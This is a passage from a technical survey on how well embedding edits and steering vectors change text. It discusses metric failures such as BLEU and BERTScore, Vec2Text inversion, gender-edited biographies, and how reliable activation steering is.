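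Suppose the original is "He teaches mathematics at a college in Ohio" and the reference is "She teaches mathematics at a college in Ohio". Here are the scores of four possible outputs, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Output | Error | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He teaches mathematics at a college in Ohio | Gender | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 84 |
| She teaches mathematics at a college in Iowa | State | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 84 |
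| She teaches physics at a college in Iowa | Subject and state | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 41 |
| She is a mathematics teacher at an Ohio college | None | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The first output is the unedited original, and its BLEU score is more than twice that of the third, which changed the gender but got two facts wrong. The first and second outputs have the same score, although the first fails on the concept and the second on a fact. The only correct output gets 0 because it shares no word pair with the reference (some versions of BLEU replace zeros with small values). Many researchers have no references, so they compare the output with the original instead, which gives a system that changes nothing a score of 100.

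BERTScore was designed to accept paraphrases. It computes a contextual vector for every token, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its scores match human judgments more closely than BLEU and ROUGE scores do, especially on paraphrases. But words that can replace each other in a sentence, such as "Ohio" and "Iowa", often have similar vectors, so a wrong fact may lower the score very little.

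Perplexity is a fluency score that needs no reference text. If a language model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and lower values mean more predictable text. But a model that has learned stereotypes may give "He is a nurse" a lower probability than "She is a nurse", so a correct edit from "she" to "he" can raise the perplexity without making the text less fluent.

### How well do the scores agree with people?

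How well automatic scores agree with human ratings depends heavily on the texts. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared the two on how well rewritten sentences kept their content, using five existing collections of system outputs and a new set of 500 rewrites. In the new set, each original has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and one that stays closer to the original wording but contains an error. For example, the rewrite with an error for "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" says that the Chinese president has lunch with the Brazilian first lady.

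The table shows how each score correlates with the human ratings. The first three scores measure similarity to the original sentence. The last comes from a language model given the writer's intended style change.

| Score | Ordinary outputs | Rewrites with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine between sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.82 |

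Pauli and colleagues suggest that similarity works on ordinary outputs because the good ones happen to stay close to the original. They designed their new set to break this link, so the low correlations are partly a result of that design. But edits made by shifting vectors could easily break the link too, since a small error in the vector could plausibly produce a fluent sentence with the wrong city.

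Small factual changes are a particular problem for BERTScore. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it scored "Revenue increased by 4%" as more similar to "Revenue increased by 40%" (0.976) than to "Revenue increased by 3.56%" (0.964). When they randomly changed one number in a sentence, BERTScore ranked the closest value above the farthest in 92 percent of cases. But with changes that followed fixed rules, such as shifting a decimal, and with comparisons between different sentences, it ranked the smaller change higher only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

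Reversed conclusions can also get high scores. *MedMeta* (2026) asked language models to draw conclusions from medical studies or from negated versions of them. In five of the six model setups, the average BERTScore was at least as high with the negated versions. On legal texts, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that BERTScore values for how well meaning was preserved were higher than human ratings in 82 percent of cases.

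Scores for the concept and for fluency can also match human ratings poorly. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared a sentiment classifier with human ratings of whether English sentences had changed sentiment, and found a correlation of 0.51, against 0.92 for GPT-4's ratings. For fluency, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-2's perplexity and 0.43 for GPT-4's ratings. For content, however, GPT-4 did slightly worse than BERTScore (0.42 against 0.50).

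Checking one claim at a time seems to work better than asking for an overall rating. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took correct answers to 100 questions and made four increasingly wrong versions of each, such as by moving the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. Six language models rated the answers against the correct one. Their ratings correlated with the level of error at −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Methods that split each answer into claims and checked each one reached −0.82 to −0.87. Llama 3.3 70B improved from −0.74 as a judge to −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims and a smaller model checked them. The test compared scores with the planted level of error, not with human ratings, and the judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

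Human judgement is still the usual standard, but how well judges agree depends on the question. Pauli and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether content was preserved (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Gharsallah and colleagues asked two evaluators whether errors planted by a person or by a model better matched the intended level, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.11).

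### What to report

Evaluators should state which target they use and report at least four results: whether the text expresses the intended concept, how well it keeps the original facts, how fluent it is, and how much is lost from decoding alone.

Splitting texts into claims distinguishes the first two examples. The teacher's sentence makes four claims: the person is a woman, teaches mathematics, works at a college, and works in Ohio. The unedited sentence gets the gender wrong and the other three facts right, while the sentence about Iowa gets the gender and two of the other facts right. For Anna Reed, the evaluators would have to decide in advance whether the women's college and the league may change.

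Separate averages can still hide how many texts fail. If 80 percent of the texts have the new gender and 80 percent keep every other fact, the share that does both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, so the evaluation should report this share too. For fluency, ratings by people or a strong language model are better evidence than perplexity.

When an inverter produces the text, some errors come from decoding and would occur even without an edit. To measure this loss, researchers can decode the unedited embeddings and compare the results with the original texts. If 85 percent of the facts are preserved without an edit and 80 percent with one, the edit accounts for 5 of the 20 points lost. Scoring a text that ignores the input gives a useful second baseline. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of recovering language from brain recordings, found that even fixed outputs unrelated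 to the recording received a substantial BERTScore.

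## Do sentences decoded from shifted embeddings say what they should?

To see what an edit has done to an embedding, we have to turn the edited vector back into text. Shen and colleagues could use the decoder half of their autoencoder, but most text encoders come without a decoder. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from the embeddings of such encoders, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They were interested in privacy, because many companies store embeddings in databases assuming that nobody can read them. Researchers have since used Vec2Text to read the embeddings they edit.

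### How the inverter works

An encoder has no simple inverse, so Morris and colleagues search for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine with the target embedding, e. Two language models guide the search:

1. The first model takes e and writes a guess. It learned to do this from millions of texts paired with their embeddings.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives a second vector, ê.
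3. The second model takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in their tests.

One test text describes the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday (11 August 1974) and the wrong town (Erlangen), and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess gave the birthday as 18 August 1954 and the town as "Egeland", and its similarity was already 0.99. Two more rounds corrected the date and town and added a missing comma.

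The second guess matters for anyone who edits embeddings, because a text with the wrong birthday and birthplace had almost the same embedding as the correct one. An edited vector that is just as close to the true counterfactual's embedding could therefore decode into a text with wrong facts.

Most of the inverter's accuracy comes from re-embedding its guesses. In one comparison, it recovered 52.0 percent of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version without those embeddings recovered 4.2 percent. The first guess has little effect on accuracy. Starting from random tokens gave 50.0 percent exact matches after 20 rounds, and starting from the first model's guess gave 51.6 percent. The final text therefore depends mainly on the target vector, as it should in a tool for reading edited embeddings.

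### What decoding loses before any edit

The table shows how well the inverter recovered unedited texts. In a wide search, the inverter keeps several candidate texts each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to e.

| Encoder | Text length | Search | Exact matches | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | First guess only | 0% | 31.9 |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 40.6% | 85.4 |
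| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds, wide search | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 50 rounds, wide search | 60.9% | 83.4 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, wide search | 8.0% | 55.0 |

The usually quoted figure of 92 percent depends on short texts and a lot of searching. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated that test and got 94 percent. They also found that inverters work best on texts of the length they were trained on. An inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

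The inverter also relies on very fine detail in the vector. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number in the embeddings to 8 bits, search worked as well as before, but BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection of texts. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, search results became about 2 percent worse, while BLEU fell to 13 percent of its original value. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, that much noise leaves a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. A vector can therefore have a high cosine with the right one and still decode to the wrong text. An edit with the same cosine could do less damage, because random noise moves a vector in directions that real texts may never vary in.

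Commercial encoders have changed since 2023. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained inverters for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base, and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces, these are the shares of texts they recovered exactly:

| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions | Wikipedia passages |
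|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

These rates are far below 92 percent partly because Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds and no wide search. More searching might raise them. Their results also show that a high BERTScore doesn't guarantee that the original wording was recovered. The reconstructions of general instructions from GTR-base had a BERTScore of 0.925, but only 11.1 percent were exact and their BLEU was 29.0.

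### Biographies with the gender changed

In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan and colleagues edited the gender in GTR-base embeddings of web biographies, then decoded the embeddings into text with an inverter trained on 64-token passages and fine-tuned on biographies. They tried three edits. LEACE erases gender, MiMiC matches the mean and covariance of the embeddings to those of the target gender, and MiMiC+ applies MiMiC and then adds twice the mean-difference vector.

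They recruited five native English speakers to judge pairs of texts, each with an original biography and an edited one. For each edit and direction there were 100 comparisons:

| Edit | Read as the target gender | More readable: original / edited | More grammatical: original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 82% | 71 / 21 | 37 / 6 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 86% | 41 / 44 | 30 / 18 |
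| MiMiC+, female to male | 84% | 76 / 14 | 38 / 13 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 88% | 41 / 46 | 34 / 21 |

The gender results are good, especially since the judges read only 90 percent of the unedited men's biographies in the MiMiC sample as being about men. The 86 percent score may therefore be close to the highest an edit could get. The much larger shift in MiMiC+ added only two percentage points in each direction.

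LEACE has no target gender, but the inverter still has to produce a pronoun. After erasure, the judges classified 66 percent of the women's biographies and 64 percent of the men's as male. The two groups became almost indistinguishable, which is the goal of erasure, but the texts were mostly about men instead of neutral.

Readability suffered only when the edit changed women to men. Avitan and colleagues conclude that grammar didn't suffer in any condition, but their test can't support this because it checks whether the judges preferred the original in more than half of all 100 comparisons, so every tie counts against finding a difference. For MiMiC from female to male, 57 comparisons were ties, and the judges preferred the original in 37 of the other 43. They preferred the original's grammar more often than the edited text's for every edit and direction, including LEACE. However, agreement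 between judges was low for grammar (0.21) and readability (0.23), compared with 0.6 for gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

These comparisons mix damage from the edit with damage from decoding, because the judges saw the original biographies rather than unedited ones that had passed through the inverter. The perplexity scores include that baseline. Under the language model Mistral 7B, the originals had a perplexity of 22.6, biographies decoded without an edit had 18.2, and edited ones had 18.3 to 19.1, so the edits barely affected fluency. An inverter can also lower perplexity by replacing an unusual detail with a common one, so the drop from 22.6 to 18.2 doesn't mean that decoding improved the writing.

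Decoding seems to lose information about people's professions, too. A classifier trained on original biographies predicted professions with 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 81.5 percent for one trained on decoded but unedited biographies. Both were tested on original biographies, so some of the drop may come from the way decoding changes the writing style.

### Doctors who became nurses

Avitan and colleagues looked for other effects of the gender edits by comparing word frequencies in biographies decoded with and without an edit. Changes that the inverter makes to both sets should mostly cancel out. When MiMiC changed men to women, "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" became more common, and "hardware", "enterprise" and "prof" became less common. When it changed women to men, "developer" and "managers" became more common, and "caring" and "classrooms" became less common. Doctors' titles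 often changed from "Dr." to "Ms."

The lists rank words by the ratio of their frequencies, and a word needs only five occurrences to qualify, so they include accidents such as "wallpapers" and strings of digits. Any single word is therefore weak evidence. The changes in profession are easier to see in the sample texts. MiMiC changed a male paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics into a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. MiMiC+ changed a man with an MD into a woman with the credentials of a registered nurse.

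We would expect these errors from class averages that mix gender with occupation, as in the earlier example of the surgeon and the nurse. The stronger edit, MiMiC+, sometimes added stereotypes with no basis in the original. One original describes a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues". In the MiMiC version, her practice included employment, property, bankruptcy and family law. The MiMiC+ version limited her to family law, including child custody and "spousal care".

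Changes to numbers and places are harder to interpret, because Avitan and colleagues found that the inverter alters them even without an edit. The licence number of the doctor who became a nurse was 67 in the unedited decoding and 325 in the edited one, and both may be wrong. In another pair, the University of Michigan became Rutgers University. We can't tell from one pair whether the edit moved the vector towards a different university or the inverter decoded the name incorrectly.

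Some of these errors don't matter for training a fair classifier. Adding MiMiC+ texts to the original biographies reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 14.3 to 10.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Adding MiMiC texts reduced the gap to 12.1 points, and deleting the gender words reduced it to 11.2. Avitan and colleagues write that training with added texts reduces the gap more than deletion does, but this is true only for MiMiC+.

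### MUtE's sentences

Saillenfest used the same kind of inverter to compare MUtE with simpler edits, and added a baseline that *Intervention Lens* lacks. For this baseline, a rule swapped the gender words in each biography, the encoder embedded the resulting counterfactual text, and the inverter decoded the embedding. The result shows how well an edit could do if it produced exactly the counterfactual text's embedding.

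The test used 628 biographies of under 32 tokens, again embedded with GTR, and changed only gender. MUtE* was given each person's true gender, so errors in predicting it could not affect the results. To test whether MUtE*'s flexibility was necessary, Saillenfest also fitted a linear surrogate, which imitates MUtE* using one affine map for each direction of change, fitted by linear regression.

| Embedding that the inverter decoded | Gender words matching the target | BLEU | Word pairs shared (ROUGE-2) | BERTScore |
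|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 46% | 61.0 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| MiMiC (linear optimal transport) | 65% | 60.5 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| MUtE* | 85% | 32.9 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Linear surrogate of MUtE* | 92% | 31.2 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| True counterfactual | 98% | 78.7 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The first column counts words such as "he", "her" and "Mrs", not whole texts, so it doesn't show how many texts are only half changed. MiMiC turned one biography into a text that begins "He received her BA", in which two of the three gender words match the target but the sentence no longer makes sense. If each of three gender words independently had a 65 percent chance of being right, all three would be right in 27 percent of texts. The real share could be higher, since errors may cluster in the same texts.

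The first and last rows would be identical if the translation hypothesis held exactly and the mean-difference vector were the true offset, but they differ widely. Adding the mean difference left more than half of the gender words unchanged and lowered BLEU by about 18 points. Either the offsets vary between biographies, or the class averages give the wrong vector, or both.

### Did the simpler edits just change too little?

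Saillenfest argues that the mean difference and MiMiC have high overlap because they barely change the embeddings, so the inverter reproduces the original text and the word-matching scores are misleadingly high. On this reading, MUtE* scores lower because it makes the deeper changes that a real edit requires.

The simpler edits leave many gender words unchanged, but they still have a large effect. The inverter produced the right gender words 98 percent of the time for true counterfactuals, so it would presumably reproduce the original gender about as reliably from unedited embeddings. Without an edit, only about 2 percent of gender words would then match the target, compared with 46 and 65 percent for the simpler edits.

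The claim about overlap fits the results less well. The decoded true counterfactuals have almost all the right gender words and still have a BLEU of 78.7. They fall 21 points short of a perfect score, and that includes all the loss from decoding, so changing gender can't explain why MUtE* scores 28 points below the mean difference, let alone 46 points below the true counterfactuals. Comparing MiMiC with the mean difference supports the same conclusion, since MiMiC's share of correct gender words is 19 percentage points higher and its BLEU is only half a point lower.

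The meaning of the scores also depends on which text the outputs are compared with. The rule-made counterfactuals are the reference in the description of the test, but the discussion of the results refers to overlap with the source text. If the counterfactuals are the reference, leaving gender unchanged lowers the score. The biography that MiMiC half changed has 24 words, three of which mark gender. An output that kept those three and copied everything else would share 21 of 24 words with the counterfactual, 18 of 23 word pairs, 16 of 22 runs of three words and 14 of 21 runs of four. Its BLEU would be 76 instead of 100. If the source is the reference, changing gender lowers the score by a similar amount, but the true counterfactuals take the full penalty and still score 78.7.

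A row for unedited embeddings would have made this clearer. As a very rough estimate, they would get a BLEU of about 60 against the counterfactual, assuming that decoding lowers the score as much as it does for the true counterfactuals and that wrong gender words lower it as much as they do in this example. The simpler edits get around half or two thirds of the gender words right but score about the same. They therefore probably lose a little of the other content, while MUtE* loses much more.

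The printed examples show this loss. The person in the half-changed biography has a BA from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a PhD from the University of South Carolina. MiMiC kept both institutions in place but added a meaningless "Tri Carolina" at the end. MUtE* got all three gender words right, but it swapped the two states, which the change of gender gave no reason to do. It put Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and the PhD at a university in Pennsylvania. In the other example, about a researcher who applies game theory to queues and inventories, MUtE* kept nearly everything, although it changed "queueing networks" to "stochastic queueing game networks".

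Saillenfest takes the BERTScore of 0.93 as evidence that MUtE* preserves the core meaning. This is doubtful, because the GTR-base reconstructions in Elaasar and Lopes' test had nearly the same BERTScore and BLEU, and almost nine in ten of them were inexact. An inexact text may still have the right facts, but neither study counted how many names, places or numbers were preserved.

The damage seems more likely to come from which vectors the map pairs with each other than from MUtE*'s nonlinear flexibility. MUtE*'s linear surrogate lost just as much overlap and changed more of the gender words, while MiMiC, which is also affine, kept nearly twice the BLEU. As the earlier example with two Gaussian classes showed, MUtE and MiMiC can map the same biography to different points even when both reproduce the target class exactly. Small differences of this kind in each of several hundred dimensions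 could add up, so that the decoded text names a different college.

### A longer translation

Adding 1.5δ or 2δ would test whether the mean difference δ is too short. If the direction were right and only the length wrong, more gender words would change and the rest of the text would stay the same, so BLEU against the true counterfactual would rise. If δ also contained information about occupation or place, a longer shift would damage those parts of the text as well. Saillenfest did not try a translation longer than δ, so the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities.

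MiMiC+ in the earlier study is such a push, since it adds 2δ after MiMiC has matched the averages. The judges' ratings improved by only two points, but MiMiC had already done well on their test, so there was little room for improvement. Avitan and colleagues observed that MiMiC+ tends to change sentence structure and overuse markers of the target gender. This suggests that δ contains more than gender, although they didn't measure how much of the original text survived. Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their sentiment edits, where 2v changed far more sentences than v but kept much less of their wording.

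MiMiC looks better in *Intervention Lens*, where judges read more than 80 percent of its texts as the target gender, than in Saillenfest's test, where only 65 percent of its gender words matched. The measures differ, since a judge can still assign a gender to a text with one wrong pronoun. The inverter may also matter, because Avitan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on biographies, which could have taught it to use the same gender throughout a text. An inverter trained this way can produce consistently gendered text from an ambiguous vector, so MiMiC's success in the decoded text is partly due to the inverter.

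### Sex and age in clinical trials

In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave the decoder an even larger role. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to accept the embedding of a clinical trial's abstract as part of its prompt and write out the abstract. A small network converts the embedding into a form that the language model can use in place of a word. With this setup, the model can handle abstracts averaging 304 tokens, much longer than the texts in the biography studies, without rounds of correction. When they embedded its outputs, the average cosine similarity with the original abstracts' embeddings was 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the best version of Vec2Text.

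To change the sex or age of a trial's participants, Ondov and colleagues added α times a fixed vector to the embedding and rescaled the result to length 1. They took the vector from the weights of a linear classifier rather than from a difference of averages. Such weights needn't point along the true offset, as the first section explained, but they worked here. With α around 1 or −1, the participants in a group of 50 decoded abstracts changed completely from one sex to the other. The age vector had a similar effect on trials with children and with older adults.

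At smaller values of α, some abstracts described only men, some only women, and some both or neither. For age, some trials had participants of intermediate ages, and others included both children and older adults. Trials may therefore need shifts of different lengths, which would fit the same-direction claim better than the same-vector claim. But decoding was also partly random, so identical vectors could have produced abstracts with different participants.

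The test is a weaker check on whether the rest of the trial stayed the same. Semantic consistency, the score for meaning, fell only somewhat when the participants changed completely. But for shifted embeddings, this score compares the decoded abstract with the shifted vector, not with the original abstract, so it can stay high even if the vector has moved towards a different disease, as long as the model describes that disease accurately.

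Ondov and colleagues also asked two medically trained co-authors to tell generated abstracts from real ones. The experts chose wrongly in 44 percent of 50 pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The generated abstracts in this test came from averages of two trials' embeddings, not from shifts in sex or age. A plausible abstract can also be unfaithful, because a capable language model can describe a believable trial but name the wrong drug.

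### Making sentences simpler

Reading level is a harder case, because simplifying a sentence may mean changing its words and structure throughout. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) used SONAR, which embeds sentences in 200 languages and has its own decoder. Decoding unedited embeddings changed the reading level by at most 0.13 of a US school grade on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length.

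Shardlow made the edit with a small neural network rather than a fixed vector, and trained it on nearly half a million pairs of complex and simpler sentences to predict the simpler sentence's embedding. The table compares the network's decoded outputs on a standard test set with those of two systems that rewrite the text directly. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, scores how well an output preserves the meaning of a reference.

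| Text | School grade | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 11.7 | – |
| Human simplifications | 8.2 | – |
| Edited embeddings | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| Text-to-text model | 7.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 0.73 |

The edited embeddings came closest to the reading level of the human simplifications but scored lowest on meaning. They also scored lowest on meaning on medical texts, which were outside the training data, with a BLEURT of 0.47 against 0.57 and 0.58 for the other systems. On those texts, the text-to-text model came closest to the human reading level. The edited embeddings also scored lowest on a learned measure of simplification quality on both collections. Shardlow reports invented content and factual errors, and found that short sentences with few names usually worked best.

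Some errors only make a sentence vaguer. One original sentence describes a moon of Uranus as "an elongated object", and the edited version calls it "the large object". Other errors rearrange the facts, as happened when Shardlow applied the network, trained only on English, to German embeddings. A German sentence stating that Google had put 17 important museums online over a year earlier became one stating that Google had made more than a thousand art museums accessible 17 years earlier.

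The training objective may contribute to such errors. A complex sentence has many acceptable simplifications, each with its own embedding, and a network that minimises squared error learns to predict their average, which may not be the embedding of any sentence. A fixed vector has this problem more severely, since it has to make the same change to every sentence. Shardlow didn't test a fixed vector, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the simplification a translation could have achieved.

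## Does adding one vector work while a model is writing?

An inverter generates text from the edited embedding alone, so a small error in the vector can put a wrong name or place in the text. A steered language model also uses its prompt and the words it has already written. Steering therefore tolerates more error in a fixed vector than rewriting does, which makes it a weaker test of whether the vector is right.

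### Making a steering vector and adding it

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) trace the term "steering vector" to Subramani, Suresh and Peters, who in 2022 searched for vectors that would make a language model produce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues obtained a vector with less computation by subtracting the hidden states of two contrasting prompts. The most common method today, contrastive activation addition, averages such differences over many pairs of prompts, which gives the mean-difference vector from earlier sections.

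For emotion, Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs like "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". At each layer, they subtracted the hidden states at the last word, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. While the model wrote, they replaced each hidden state h with

h + αv

Here v is the scaled vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards sadness. They did this in a block of neighbouring layers, for every word the model generated and for the words in the prompt that named its subject.

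Other researchers add the vector elsewhere. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer, chose layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and changed only the last token's hidden state. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) steered a small subset of attention heads. They chose the heads that most affected traits spread over a long response, such as writing in verse, and reported better results than when they used probes to choose the heads.

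Which tokens receive the vector matters for the translation hypothesis. Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt can change the hidden states of all the later tokens, and not necessarily by the same vector. Steering only the last token leaves the original "he" in the context, while steering every token also changes hidden states before the pronoun, which the edit would not affect. Even if the offsets at a given position were constant, neither method would exactly reproduce the effect of editing the prompt.

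If the unscaled mean difference were the true offset, adding it once would be correct. But researchers usually try the vector at several strengths and keep the one that works best, so a success supports at most the claim that the offsets share a direction.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. They computed the vector from hidden states at the answer token and measured how much steering raised the log-odds of the target answer. For several behaviours, steering lowered the log-odds on almost half of the questions.

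Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same with 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way (3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour). Adding a fixed vector just before the softmax would change the log-odds of A against B by the same amount in every question, which would help the target answer when it is A and hurt it when it is B. For steering to favour the target answer under both letters, the layers after layer 13 must therefore process the vector differently from question to question, and this goes wrong on about a third of them.

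The standard recipe measures offsets after the model has read an answer but adds their average before it has given one. This mismatch can explain at most part of the unreliability. Braun and colleagues also tried vectors from prompts that end before the answer and differ in whether their instructions or examples encourage the behaviour. These vectors worked about as well as the standard ones and were just as unreliable.

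Irrelevant features of the questions also affect how well steering works. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better for one behaviour when the target answer was B and for another when it was A. Balancing removes the letter from the average vector, but the model can still respond to that vector differently depending on the letter.

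Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose offsets pointed in similar directions. This similarity is the best predictor of success, and it is closely related to the translation hypothesis. Steering also worked better when the two sets of hidden states overlapped less along the steering vector. Too little data probably doesn't explain the failures. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most behaviours, and the reliability tests used 250 pairs.

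*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering failed by their geometry. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's hidden state pointed away from the steering vector. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts. But the hidden state could also point away because the prompt expresses the opposite value of the concept, in which case a longer steering vector might work. In another 10 to 27 percent of failures, small changes to the hidden state had large, erratic effects.

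A vector can also fail when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues took vectors from plain prompts and used them on prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the target behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer usually remained so, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. In a more extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues found that the same vector had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

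### Steering against prompting

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a steered model still writes well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had two Gemma-2 models answer ordinary instructions while steered towards one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. For each concept, they used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to test it.

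They also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
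| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model for the concept worked far better than adding the mean difference, and the gap was wider in the larger model. But ReFT-r1, which also adds a single vector in this test, scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so the low score doesn't show that one vector is too simple an edit. ReFT-r1 is trained to find vectors that make the model more likely to write texts containing the concept. Much of the mean difference's shortfall therefore comes from the choice of vector.

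The training texts may also have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ones that didn't, in response to different instructions, so the difference between their averages includes differences in the two models' writing. In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to the benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled sparse-autoencoder features more carefully. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615.

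With every method, the models followed their instructions less well as steering strength rose. In the earlier layers, the concept rating eventually fell too. Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit. They set their maximum strength just past the point where the text became incoherent. The concept was most visible in the text at 40 percent of that maximum, where fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its normal level.

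### Detecting a concept and producing it

In the AxBench results, the probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagram to explain how the best vectors for the two tasks could differ greatly. To illustrate this with made-up numbers, suppose that rewriting an English text in Chinese always adds (20, 4) to its hidden state. Within each language, texts have a standard deviation of 20 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The first coordinate changes more, but it varies so much between texts that it is a poor indicator of the language. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the best linear detector has weights proportional to (0.05, 4), about 78 degrees away from the offset. Adding those weights to an English text's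 hidden state would produce almost none of the change in the first coordinate.

In their experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues found that vectors learned through detection also steered well, which is closer to the opposite of the possibility shown in the diagram. They trained a non-linear classifier at each layer, found the direction that most affected its predictions, and added that direction to every token. At making a model rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, vectors from this classifier and from ordinary linear probes both beat the mean difference. All the methods scored about the same at rewriting sentences in Chinese, German or Spanish. Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that detection vectors can steer, because telling English from Chinese doesn't require being able to translate one into the other.

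They also built a vector from product reviews rated from one to five. Changing the vector's strength moved the average rating of generated reviews smoothly between the extremes.

The two studies differ on whether probes or mean differences steer better. They used different concepts and training texts, and Wu and colleagues steered one layer at a time, while Beaglehole and colleagues steered most or all layers together. Any of these choices could affect which method works better, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

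### Letting the push depend on the text

If offsets vary between texts, an edit that varies with the text should work better. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) map each hidden state non-linearly to new coordinates, add a fixed vector there, convert the result back, and restore whatever part of the hidden state the new coordinates left out. The same fixed vector can then move different hidden states in different directions in the original space, just as rotating a circle of months moves each month in a different direction.

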